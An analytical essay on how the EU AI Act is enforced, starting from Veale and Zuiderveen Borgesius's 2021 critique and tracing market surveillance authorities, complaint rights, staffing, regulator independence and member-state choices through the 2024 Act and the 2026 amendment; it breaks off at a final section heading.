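# Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius on enforcing the EU AI Act: the 2021 critique and what became of it

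## How the 2021 draft meant to enforce its rules

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a small number of uses, sets requirements for others it classes as high-risk, and leaves most enforcement to public authorities in the member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, adopted an amended text in 2024 and changed it again in July 2026.

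A few months after the Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission had taken the draft's enforcement system from product-safety law and that the system would work badly for AI. Michael Veale, the first author, was a lecturer in digital rights and regulation at University College London, and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius was a professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Their article, published in *Computer Law Review International* (issue 4 of 2021), discusses enforcement only in its last part. The rest covers loopholes in the draft's prohibitions, the influence of private standards bodies, transparency duties that add little to existing law, and the danger that the Act would stop member states from making stricter rules of their own.

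### The product-safety model

The EU's common approach to product safety is called the New Legislative Framework. It began in 1985 as the "New Approach" and was restated in a 2008 decision, from which the 2021 draft took much of its wording.

EU law on toys is an example. It sets general safety requirements, which European standards bodies turn into technical specifications, such as the standard EN 71-14 for trampolines. A maker who follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming the toy meets the law. The maker checks the trampoline against the requirements, puts the CE mark on it and may then sell it in every member state without prior approval from a public body. National market surveillance authorities check products already on the market and can order unsafe ones to be withdrawn.

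Some products need an outside assessment before sale. The maker hires a "notified body" to do it, usually a private certification firm, such as the Dutch Liftinstituut for lifts. The maker remains responsible for the product, on the theory that whoever designed and built it knows it best. For medicines, by contrast, a public authority such as the European Medicines Agency assesses the drug before anyone may sell it.

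The draft applied this model to two groups of high-risk systems. One was AI in products that EU safety law already covered, such as toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices. The other was stand-alone software for sensitive uses in eight areas, including hiring, education, access to welfare benefits, policing and border control. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, would have been a "provider", the draft's term for anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The provider would have had to meet requirements on training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security. It would then have assessed its own compliance, applied the CE mark and registered the software in a public EU database.

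Providers could assess almost all stand-alone systems themselves. The exception was remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, which required the involvement of a notified body. Even then, providers could assess their own systems once official standards existed and they had followed them.

The draft's other rules banned certain manipulative systems, social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. They also required disclosure of chatbots, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes. Authorities would enforce all these rules only after the fact, and nobody would certify compliance in advance.

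### From a malfunction to a withdrawal order

Suppose an employer notices that the ranking software gives older applicants lower scores. The draft called the employer the "user" (the 2024 Act says "deployer"). Article 29(4) obliged users to monitor high-risk systems and tell the provider about new risks or malfunctions, so the employer would first report the problem to the company that sold the software.

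The provider also had to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system was in use, drawing partly on what users reported. Article 62 required it to report any serious incident, and any malfunction that breached EU law protecting fundamental rights, to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Age discrimination in hiring would plausibly count. The report was due as soon as the provider had established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of learning of the problem. If the report concerned fundamental rights, the authority had to inform the national bodies that enforce those rights.

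Enforcement therefore depended heavily on the provider's judgement about its own product, although an authority could also investigate on its own initiative or follow up complaints. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the draft gave rejected applicants no right to lodge a complaint.

The authority's powers to act on a case came from an existing law. Article 14 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), obliges member states to give market surveillance authorities the powers of investigation and enforcement they need. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which compared policy options, lists what this would mean for AI: on-site and remote inspections, demands for documents, orders to fix faults, bans, recalls and penalties.

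That regulation deals with manufactured goods, so the draft had to broaden two of its terms. In October 2021, Commission official Kilian Gross told national delegates that "economic operator" would now include users, and "product" would include every AI system, including software sold on its own (Gross, 2021, *Proposal for AI Act*). Adding users was the bigger step, since product law normally doesn't regulate people who merely use a product.

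Article 64 added powers specific to AI. Authorities would get full access to the data a provider had used to train, validate and test its system. They could also obtain the source code if they needed it to judge compliance and made a reasoned request.

An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangered health, safety or fundamental rights had to evaluate it against all the Act's requirements. If the system failed, the authority would order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period. If the problem crossed borders, the authority also had to inform the Commission and the other member states. If the provider did nothing, the authority could impose provisional measures, and the other countries had three months to object. If nobody objected, the measures stood and every member state had to restrict the system accordingly. If a country did object, the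 Commission had nine months from notification to decide whether the measures were justified. An authority could also demand action on a system that met every requirement but was still dangerous, subject to review by the Commission.

### Which authority, and what fines

"The" market surveillance authority was really several bodies. Article 63 assigned them according to where the AI system was in use:

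| AI system | Market surveillance authority in the 2021 draft |
| --- | --- |
| Part of a product under listed EU safety laws (toys, lifts, machinery, medical devices) | The authority already responsible for that product |
| Sold or used by regulated financial institutions | The financial supervisor |
| Remote biometric identification for law enforcement; other high-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control | Either the data protection authority or the body that supervises the police, immigration or asylum service concerned |
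| Used by EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Everything else, including hiring, education and welfare | A body of the member state's choosing |

Each country had to name a "national supervisory authority", which would enforce the rules itself unless the country had organisational reasons to split the job. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, published with the draft, member states could give the task to existing sector regulators. The chosen body had to work objectively and impartially, and to have enough permanent staff who understood AI, data, fundamental rights and safety risks. Governments would report to the Commission every year on whether it had enough money and staff.

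Other regulators, such as those enforcing equality law, could demand a provider's documentation for a stand-alone high-risk system. If the documentation did not show whether the system had broken the law, they could ask the market surveillance authority to arrange technical tests. The draft also created a European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of national supervisors and chaired by the Commission, but the Board could only advise.

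Under Article 71, the maximum fine for breaching a prohibition or the data quality requirements was €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The percentage gave the higher figure once turnover passed €500 million, so a company with €2 billion in sales could be fined up to €120 million. A small start-up could be fined up to €30 million, possibly more than the whole firm was worth. The maximum fines for other breaches were lower. Member states would decide the penalties for public bodies, which mattered because several of the high-risk areas, especially policing and border control, belong largely to the state.

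### The Commission's case for the design

The Commission considered relying only on checks before sale or only on checks after sale, and judged a combination the most effective. It also chose to let providers do the check before sale themselves. Its main argument was that AI was changing quickly and the expertise to audit it was only beginning to accumulate. Compulsory outside certification would therefore have depended on auditors who mostly did not exist yet, whereas providers already had the data, the design records and the engineers.

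The European Commission had also considered separate regimes for products such as toys and systems such as hiring algorithms. Product-style assessment would have applied only to safety risks. For systems that threatened fundamental rights, providers would have had documentation duties and users would have had heavier risk management duties. The Commission rejected this because fundamental rights law already bound the users of such systems but left a gap for the companies that built them. Employers must not discriminate, whether or not they use software, but before the Act much less law governed how the software's developers chose training data or tested for bias. The product model has an advantage here because it regulates the people who make the design decisions.

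The case for using existing authorities is strongest for AI inside products. An inspector of medical devices already knows what a scanner is for and how it can hurt a patient. A separate AI regulator would have to learn this, and the manufacturer would answer to two bodies for one machine. As Gross told the national delegates, article 63 explicitly aimed to avoid such duplication. The argument also applies to a bank's credit-scoring model, since financial supervisors already examine how banks manage their risks. It is weaker for stand-alone systems. The Commission acknowledged that some of them might have no supervisor, and in those cases there was no sector knowledge to draw on.

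Borrowed powers were also attractive because they were ready to use. Common EU market surveillance rules dated from 2008, and the 2019 regulation updated them for online sales and long supply chains. National authorities would not have to wait for a new law setting out how to inspect a company or warn their counterparts abroad. The arrangement also looked cheap. The European Commission estimated that each member state would need between 1 and 25 extra full-time posts, depending on what it already had, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius disputed this figure.

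The draft also aimed to protect the single market, its main legal basis. Some governments were already considering their own AI rules, and the Commission feared that providers would face 27 sets of requirements. Under the draft, a provider would meet one set, assess its system once and sell throughout the EU. Enforcement would also cross borders. Under the three-month procedure, a dangerous system caught by one authority would have to be withdrawn from the other national markets too. Governments could still decide how to organise their authorities, which no doubt made the proposal easier for them to accept.

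The Commission could also cite public support. In its memorandum, it reported that more than half of those with a view on enforcement favoured self-assessment before sale combined with enforcement afterwards. The figures in the impact assessment show weaker support for self-assessment. While 62% of respondents backed combining checks before and after sale, 28% wanted an outside assessor to do the first check on high-risk systems and 21% supported self-assessment. Respondents could evidently back more than one option. It was business respondents who preferred to assess themselves.

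The Commission itself said that self-assessment was reasonable only if combined with "strong ex-post enforcement", meaning authorities that actually investigate and have the resources to do so. This part of its case needed the most evidence, and the record of product regulation offered mixed support. The European Union had conceded in the recitals to the 2019 regulation that market surveillance authorities had shortcomings in resources, coordination and powers, and that some member states policed their markets more rigorously than others.

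## What Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued about enforcement

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius make their argument about enforcement in fourteen paragraphs near the end of the article, with some remarks in an earlier passage on deepfakes. They object to the Commission extending market surveillance to rules of a different kind, though not to its use for toys or lifts. In their view, the authorities lacked the skills, staff and outside pressure to enforce these rules.

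### Product inspectors and rules about conduct

Only the high-risk part of the draft resembled product law. Its requirements concerned how a company designs, documents and tests a system before selling it. The prohibitions and most of the transparency duties also concerned what people do with a system afterwards. The draft nevertheless assigned enforcement of all these rules to market surveillance authorities. It added users to the "economic operators" subject to these authorities' powers, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call a bold reinterpretation of the Market Surveillance Regulation.

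The reinterpretation would probably have worked legally, since one EU regulation can widen the terms of another, but the authorities might not have been able to do the work involved. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the examples of looking for synthetic content on social networks, assessing manipulative practices by any professional user, and scrutinising the "digital welfare state", the software governments use to run benefit systems.

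The deepfake rule obliged professional users to disclose that a realistic image, recording or video was artificial. To enforce it against a suspicious video on a social network, an authority would have to establish that an AI system had made the video, find out who had posted it, and show that this person was acting professionally and that no exemption applied, such as the one for artistic expression. Authorities can compel online intermediaries to help them, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read this power as clearly covering only intermediaries that facilitate the sale of an infringing product. Someone who posts a deepfake is using an AI system to communicate, not selling one, so the social network might not have to identify the account holder. The authorities were also unlikely to have the necessary forensic expertise. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest that if the EU needed a rule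 on professional deepfakes at all, consumer protection authorities might be better placed to enforce it, since EU law already banned most of the misleading commercial practices involved.

The draft prohibited public authorities from scoring people's trustworthiness if the score led to unjustified treatment, or to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the original data. The Commission's example was welfare software for spotting children who need social care, which would break the rule if it relied on irrelevant facts about the parents, such as a divorce or a missed doctor's appointment. An inspector would therefore have to decide which facts about a family are relevant to a child's safety, and whom to hold responsible. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected vendors to blame the agency that used the score, and the agency to answer that the score was never the sole basis for its decision.

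The argument is weaker for chatbots because the provider had to disclose them, so an authority could examine the product without having to identify the person running it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concede most of this, but they argue that the distinction between provider and user becomes unclear when somebody uses a general text generator, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, to write posts for Twitter.

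The draft also let member states choose the market surveillance authority for hiring, education and welfare software. A government that chose its equality regulator would have had staff who were used to questions in these areas. That regulator would still have had powers designed for goods, such as withdrawal and recall, which suit a faulty machine better than the way a benefits office treats its claimants. The mismatch would have been worst in countries that gave the work to their product inspectors.

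### Expertise and the staff estimate

The Commission didn't expect authorities that lack specialists to hire many. It estimated that each member state would need 1 to 25 extra posts. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius take this estimate to cover "the entire enforcement" of the Act, and call it "dangerously optimistic".

Across the EU's 27 countries, the estimate is between 27 and 675 posts. The European Commission applies it in the impact assessment to the supervisory authority that each country had to designate, including that authority's market monitoring. The estimate presumably leaves out inspectors who already checked medical devices or lifts and would now have to check the AI in them, so "the entire enforcement" slightly overstates what the Commission counted.

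Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius don't mention a bigger problem with the estimate. The European Commission used the same range for four of its policy options. The lightest was a voluntary label, and the heaviest was compulsory requirements for every AI system, whatever its risk. It's hard to see how both could need the same number of officials. The Commission also thought that staffing needs would be much the same with or without checks before sale, because authorities would have either those checks to supervise or more incidents to deal with. It gave no expected number of systems, inspections or incidents to support this. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) repeats the range for the option the Commission chose and adds that authorities would need "sufficient technological expertise and resources".

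Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in a footnote that the larger data protection authorities have hundreds of staff. The European Commission had made the same comparison in more detail, also in a footnote. Data protection authorities usually had 20 to 60 staff in small member states and 150 to 250 in big ones, and Germany had 700. The upper limit for AI, 25 posts, is between a tenth and a sixth of the data protection staff of a typical big country. Even if every member state had hired the maximum, the EU would have gained fewer officials than Germany already employed on data protection.

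This comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission because it sets additional posts against whole workforces. Data protection law also applies to almost every organisation that keeps records about people, whereas the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. But each AI case could be harder. An official might have to examine training data or source code, and the Commission listed the difficulty of verifying AI systems' compliance with the law among the problems the Act should solve. It proposed making providers keep documentation and logs, which would make audits easier. That is a reasonable answer for hiring software from a known company, but it does little about anonymous deepfakes.

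Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius offer no estimate of their own, so "dangerously optimistic" is a judgement. But I doubt many readers of the Commission's figures would disagree about the low end, because one extra official could hardly cover hiring, education, welfare and the prohibitions.

The authorities would also have had few outsiders to learn from. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius note that in other fields, certification firms explain the rules to companies and tell regulators how those rules work in practice. Under the draft, providers would instead assess nearly all stand-alone systems themselves.

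### Complaints

A small authority relies on others to tell it what to investigate. Under the draft, it would learn of problems mainly through reports passed from user to provider to authority, but neither the user nor the provider has much to gain from reporting its own problems. The people a system affects had no formal place in this chain.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius contrast this with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under the GDPR, people can complain to a data protection authority and go to court if they are unhappy with its response, and organisations can bring complaints on their behalf. The draft AI Act included none of these rights, and it did not let a rejected job applicant sue the software company or the employer for breaching it. At best, a claimant in a national negligence case might argue that the Act's technical standards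 showed what a careful company would have done. Only those with duties under the Act could challenge an authority's decisions, so an employer could contest an order against it, but the applicant could not contest the authority's decision to do nothing.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius cite the *Schrems* case to show why complaints matter when regulators are reluctant to take on powerful technology firms. In 2013 Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish data protection commissioner that Facebook was sending his data to the United States. The commissioner declined to investigate. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2015 the Court of Justice struck down "Safe Harbour", the arrangement under which many companies made such transfers. The complaint led to this ruling only because Schrems could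 take the regulator to court. The draft AI Act gave affected people no way to complain to a regulator or to challenge one in court.

They could still have complained to an authority. The Market Surveillance Regulation requires authorities to have procedures for following up complaints and to take complaints into account when deciding what to check. The Commission's guidance on product law goes further, telling member states to ensure that consumers and other interested parties can complain and get an appropriate follow-up. But Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that the law itself only obliges authorities to handle complaints competently and to treat them like any other source of information. An authority could read the applicant's complaint, give it a low priority and take no further action.

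They suggest the EU Timber Regulation of 2010, a law against trade in illegally logged wood, as a better model. Under it, they write, authorities must accept "substantiated concerns" from civil society and other groups, and should "endeavour" to check the companies involved. The proposal is modest, because the passage they cite is a recital, which explains a law's purpose and isn't binding by itself, and "endeavour" leaves an authority plenty of room to do nothing. It also falls well short of the GDPR, because it gives complainants no way to go to court. But it comes from product regulation, so the Commission could have adopted it without abandoning its own approach.

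Complaint rights would also have made the planned public database of high-risk systems more useful. Providers would have to upload their instructions for use, except for systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control, and users would have to follow those instructions. A company that built a hiring tool for its own use would have to register it too, although Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected some firms to resist in court by claiming trade secrets. A trade union could compare a hiring tool's instructions with what an employer was doing and find a breach, but it could only pass its findings to the authority and hope for a response. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the lack of clear complaint rights would "significantly" hamper this kind of enforcement from below.

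### Independence, fines and the GDPR's own record

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that market surveillance authorities "are not guaranteed to be independent of the Government", as data protection authorities must be under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They don't develop the point, but it follows fairly easily from the rest of the draft Act. Market surveillance authorities are typically government departments or agencies, and many high-risk systems belong to the state, so one ministry could end up inspecting another's welfare software. The draft required authorities to act objectively and impartially, but that would not have stopped a minister from controlling the inspectors' budget or priorities.

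Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the maximum fines but do not argue that they are too low or too high. They also do not propose that data protection authorities should enforce the Act in general, as the EU's data protection bodies did that summer. They note only that these authorities would have a role in overseeing law enforcement users and EU institutions. Their description simplifies the draft Act slightly, because a member state could instead give that role to the body that already supervised its police, immigration or asylum services.

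Their reticence makes sense given what they say about the GDPR. Data protection authorities are independent, the larger ones have hundreds of staff, and people can complain to them and take them to court. Yet Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe data protection enforcement as suffering from "inaction and paralysis", citing a European Parliament resolution of March 2021. If enforcement works badly even with all these features, adding them to the AI Act would not have guaranteed that it was enforced well.

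Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue from the GDPR's record that if enforcement is poor even where people can complain, it will probably be poorer where they can't. This is plausible, but it depends on the two systems being otherwise alike. Market surveillance authorities had some advantages, including providers' duty to report serious incidents and the power to take a product off the market throughout the EU. They also don't explain what caused the paralysis in GDPR enforcement. If the cause was a staff shortage, for instance, more complaints might only have added to the backlog. *Schrems* is good evidence that a complaint can force a reluctant regulator to act, but it is one case, and it took more than two years to reach judgment.

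### How other scholars received the argument

Early readers often cited the article on points other than enforcement. Cserne, Ducato and Živković, in *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"*, a response from the University of Aberdeen, cited it on the tension between trade rules and fundamental rights and on how small harms from manipulation can add up. They said separately that the prohibitions "might be difficult to enforce in practice".

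Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, cited the article when discussing the danger that the Act would block stricter national rules. Edwards took a similar view of enforcement in *The EU AI Act* (2022), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, writing that "enforcement, if any" would fall mainly to market surveillance authorities. Edwards also observed that the draft had no word for the person affected by an AI system. The "user" was the organisation using the system, such as an employer or council. Edwards thought that dividing duties in this way had worked relatively well for physical products but would come under strain with AI services that customers can reuse in unforeseen ways.

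The American law professor Margot Kaminski gave the fullest response, in an October 2021 review for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. She praised the article warmly and repeated the point about product regulators taking on tasks far outside their usual work. Both Kaminski and Edwards had some connection to the article, in which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thank Edwards for comments or discussion and Kaminski for convening a workshop.

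In a Jotwell review, Kaminski criticized the paper on one point. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had treated the lack of complaint rights mainly as bad regulatory design, but Kaminski thought the absence of individual rights was "more shocking" to people used to the GDPR and wished they had spent more time on it. Kaminski also asked whether the gap was a real problem, or whether other EU laws already gave affected people recourse.

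A job applicant rejected after being ranked by software could complain to a data protection authority about the use of personal data, or bring a discrimination claim against the employer. An equality body could also use its powers under the draft Act to look into the software. But the applicant had no right to make it do so, and no right to be told whether the provider had met the Act's requirements for training data and testing. Without that information, an applicant whom the software had ranked too low might never have learned that they had a claim.

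## Who enforces the Act: product regulators, data protection authorities and independence

In June 2021 the EU's data protection regulators asked for national data protection authorities to enforce the AI Act as well as the GDPR. The request came from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

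### The case for data protection authorities and the case against

The EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) starts from the overlap between the draft Act and the GDPR. Most AI systems covered by the draft would process personal data, so data protection authorities would be checking many of them anyway under the GDPR. These authorities already had some understanding of AI and some experience assessing risks to fundamental rights. If another body enforced the AI Act, a company selling hiring software would answer to two regulators, who might interpret the rules differently.

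Their other argument was about independence. The EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights require an independent authority to check compliance with data protection rules. The draft's limits on live facial recognition by police were data protection rules, since the Commission had based them on the treaty article about data protection. Yet the draft didn't require supervisory authorities to be independent, and a government could have let the body that already oversaw the police supervise police AI too. The EDPB and EDPS wanted the Act to make all supervisory authorities "completely independent".

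That legal argument supports only part of what they asked for. It applies to police facial recognition, but it would not require a government to choose an independent authority for exam-marking software.

The EDPB asked again in July 2024, after the Act's adoption, but for somewhat less. According to a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, *EDPB Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities*, the board's Statement 3/2024 recommended data protection authorities as the regulators for AI in policing, migration, courts and elections. It also recommended that governments consider them for other listed high-risk uses that affect personal data, and make them the single point of contact for the public and for other countries' regulators.

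Some of the best evidence against the idea comes from the regulators. The EDPS welcomed its own role as market surveillance authority for EU institutions, but the 2021 opinion says the new duties would need "significantly higher financial and human resources". It also questions how a data protection supervisor could do a market surveillance authority's ordinary work, such as laboratory checks on product samples, and warns that the new tasks could crowd out the old ones. A national data protection authority asked to inspect the AI in a lift would have the same difficulty.

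In *Market Surveillance and Control of AI Systems in the Union Market*, a legal commentary on article 74 of the Act, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) point out that national data protection authorities were already struggling with their caseload and had done especially little to enforce the EU's directive on police data. They doubt that these authorities could take on AI cases without more money.

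The limited remit of data protection authorities is another possible objection, but a weaker one than it looks, because a new law can widen a regulator's remit, as the draft did for product inspectors. The AI Act does cover systems that use no personal data, such as software that controls the pressure in an industrial boiler, and its accuracy and security requirements go well beyond data protection. A wider remit wouldn't give the authorities engineers, so the objection about expertise still stands for AI inside products. For hiring or welfare software, product inspectors had no obvious advantage either.

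### What the 2024 Act decided

The European Parliament and the Council left most of the choice of enforcer to national governments. Each country must name at least one market surveillance authority, one of which acts as the single point of contact. For AI in toys, lifts and medical devices, the enforcer is still, by default, the authority that already checks the product. For hiring, education and most welfare software, a government may choose any body.

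Article 74(8) makes an exception for high-risk systems used in policing, migration, border control, courts and elections. For these systems, a government must choose either a data protection authority or another authority set up under "the same conditions" as the supervisors of police data. Those conditions, set out in a 2016 directive, include freedom from outside instructions. A police inspectorate that took orders from an interior minister could have qualified under the 2021 draft, but it can't under the 2024 Act. Article 74(8) also covers courts and elections, which the corresponding rule in the draft left out, but it bars market surveillance from interfering with judges' decisions.

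Article 74(9) keeps the Commission's proposal to make the European Data Protection Supervisor the market surveillance authority for EU institutions, but adds an exception for the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

Article 77 gives a smaller role to bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, ombudsmen and data protection authorities that have no other job under the Act. They can demand documents on listed high-risk systems and request technical tests, powers that the final 2024 text kept from the draft. An equality body can find out how a provider tested its hiring software for bias, but it can't use the AI Act to fine the provider or order the software off the market.

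Governments have interpreted the category very differently. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks national implementation, counted 20 such bodies each in Belgium, Germany and Spain, and one each in Hungary and Latvia.

The 2024 Act gave the data protection regulators much of what they wanted for policing and migration, and very little elsewhere. Even in policing, it left one of their objections unresolved. In 2021 the EDPB and EDPS had objected that requiring market surveillance authorities to report to the Commission was incompatible with independence. Article 74(2) still requires an annual report, including on prohibited practices. This seems a minor problem, since a regulator can report on its past year's work without taking orders from the Commission.

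### What the member states chose

Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, made the most systematic early count of the authorities that member states had named or proposed. From February to July 2025, Pinto searched government, parliamentary, press and legal websites, often with machine translation, and found plans for 14 of the 27 countries. Nine of the 14 made their data protection authority a market surveillance authority: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland gave theirs no such role.

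Most of these were plans, not yet law. Two barely counted as plans, since the Bulgarian text came from a minor party in parliament and the German one was a working paper from before the 2025 election. Without these two, the count is eight to four. The count also gives large and small roles equal weight. Luxembourg wanted its data protection authority to lead, whereas Ireland's is one of 15 market surveillance authorities.

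These arrangements had changed somewhat by June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's list shows data protection authorities with a role in Malta and, under draft laws, in the Netherlands and Slovakia, and Pinto reports that France chose its data protection authority for 15 areas of AI use. But the list names only the Commissioner of Communications for Cyprus, and Bulgaria had still not appointed any authority. If the other seven countries in Pinto's group kept to their plans, eleven member states had given their data protection authority a role or proposed to.

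Many governments preferred communications or network regulators, which neither side in the 2021 dispute had proposed. These regulators lead, or would lead under current proposals, in Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. They know digital technology and are used to dealing with large companies, but they are as new to welfare decisions and hiring discrimination as product inspectors are.

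According to Pinto, Germany's draft law passed over the data protection authorities partly because they "focus primarily on the protection of fundamental rights", which the government saw as a possible barrier to innovation. The authorities called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". Both sides largely agree that these authorities prioritise fundamental rights, but they disagree about whether this makes them suited to enforcing the Act.

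The table shows how five countries had divided the work by June 2026, mainly according to the Future of Life Institute.

| Country | Lead or coordinating authority | Data protection authority's role | Legal status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | One of three market surveillance authorities | In force since August 2025 |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Not a market surveillance authority | In force since October 2025 |
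| Luxembourg | Data protection authority | Main market surveillance authority and single point of contact | Draft law from December 2024 |
| Netherlands | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate | Most listed high-risk uses, prohibitions and transparency | Draft law from April 2026 |
| Hungary | Minister for Enterprise Development | May request documents under article 77 | Government decree of 2025 |

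The Dutch plan is the most detailed attempt to combine the two kinds of expertise. In a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, 2026), the government proposed ten market surveillance authorities. Inspectorates would supervise AI in the products they already check, so the labour inspectorate would handle lifts and the health inspectorate would handle medical devices. Financial supervisors would cover banks and insurers, and two senior judicial officers would supervise AI in the courts.

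The data protection authority would get most of what was left, including hiring, education, welfare, policing, migration and nearly all the prohibitions. The government reasoned that no regulator had powers that fitted these areas well, and that giving each area to a different body would mean building up AI expertise several times over. The digital infrastructure inspectorate would be the single point of contact and would coordinate the other regulators jointly with the data protection authority.

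The government also wanted to separate AI Act work from GDPR work inside the data protection authority. One board member would be responsible for the AI Act and would have to consent to decisions under it. The separation may ease the worry that a data protection authority would treat every AI problem as a data protection problem. It also gives up part of the advantage that the EDPB and EDPS had claimed in 2021 for having a single regulator apply both laws together.

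Luxembourg's draft comes closer to what they had asked for, because the same authority would both lead and deal with the public. Denmark put a government agency in charge and gave its data protection authority and court administration narrower roles. Italy left its data protection authority out of market surveillance, but that authority can still enforce the GDPR against anyone who uses AI to process personal data.

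### How independent an authority has to be

Article 70(1) of the 2024 Act requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". The word "independently" was an improvement on the 2021 draft, which required only objectivity and impartiality. But the Market Surveillance Regulation already required market surveillance authorities to be independent, as the EDPB and EDPS noted in 2021.

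The GDPR requires much more. Members of a data protection authority must act with "complete independence" and may not take instructions. They serve for at least four years, and a government can't dismiss them for decisions it dislikes. The authority chooses its own staff and has its own public budget. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken an earlier version of the independence rule by ending its data protection commissioner's term early.

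Article 70(1) has no equivalent rules on appointment, dismissal or budgets. It sets standards of conduct for officials but doesn't protect them from a minister who wants them to act otherwise. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's remark that market surveillance authorities need not be independent of the government therefore still holds for most of the Act.

Hungary is a test case for how little article 70(1) might require, because its market surveillance authority is a minister. A defender of the arrangement could say that the article concerns how cases are handled, and that a ministry's officials can treat companies fairly and keep their distance from them. In product safety, where ministries and their agencies often carry out inspections, the main danger is usually that an inspector gets too close to a manufacturer. Ireland also made a minister its single point of contact, although it planned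 to hand the job to a new AI office in 2026.

The defence works reasonably well for a toy company but badly when the state itself uses the AI. Suppose a Hungarian welfare office scored claimants in a way that the Act prohibits. The Minister for Enterprise Development would have to act against another part of the same government, and the minister's career depends on the prime minister. Officials might still do their work honestly, but nothing in article 70(1) would protect them if the minister told them to drop the case. A minister responsible for business also has an interest in being lenient with domestic firms.

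Article 74(8) should prevent the worst version of this problem, because a minister can hardly meet its conditions for supervising high-risk AI in policing or migration. Hungary therefore seems to need a second authority for those areas, but the Future of Life Institute lists none. Hungary still has time to appoint one before the main requirements begin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses. But article 74(8) doesn't cover high-risk welfare software or the ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025.

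Whether Hungary's arrangement breaches article 70(1) is uncertain. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou found that no national court had yet asked the Court of Justice to interpret the Market Surveillance Regulation, which uses similar language. A court could read "independently" strictly and rule out a minister. It could also reason that the legislators demanded full independence in article 74(8) but chose not to in article 70(1). The second reading looks more likely from the text.

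### Requests for documents after the 2026 amendment

The 2026 amendment did not change the rules on independence and the choice of authority in articles 70(1) and 74, but it rewrote the first part of article 77. Under the 2024 text, an equality body could demand documents directly from a provider and had to tell the market surveillance authority it had done so. The body now sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must give it access and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer "without undue delay".

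The European Data Protection Board and Supervisor had commented on this idea in Joint Opinion 1/2026, adopted on 20 January 2026 (Pingen 2026, *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*). They didn't oppose a central contact point, but in their press release they asked the legislators to make clear that market surveillance authorities would only pass requests on, and that data protection authorities would keep their independence and powers. A law firm's summary, Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, adds that market surveillance authorities were not to judge whether a request was necessary or proportionate.

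They got the second of these safeguards. The final article 77 does not affect the powers or independence of the requesting bodies, and according to recital 36 they may still go straight to a company if another law allows it. A data protection authority can therefore still use its GDPR powers against a provider or an employer. An equality body with weak investigative powers under national law has no such alternative and loses more from the change.

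The first safeguard is missing from the final text. A body may have documents only where it needs them to fulfil its mandate, and the article doesn't say who decides whether it needs them. A cautious market surveillance authority could read this as permission to examine the request before passing it on. The phrase "without undue delay" also sets no deadline in days.

The amendment also helps the requesting bodies. Article 77 now covers information as well as documents, and it no longer limits requests to listed high-risk systems. The requesting bodies and the authorities they ask must help each other, and a small ombudsman's office may find it easier to ask one domestic authority than to pursue a software company abroad.

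How well this works will depend on the authority that receives the request. In the Netherlands, the human rights institute investigating a hiring tool would send its request to the data protection authority. In Hungary, the data protection authority is the only body on the country's article 77 list, and it would have to ask the minister.

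## Complaints, fines and staff in the final Act and in practice

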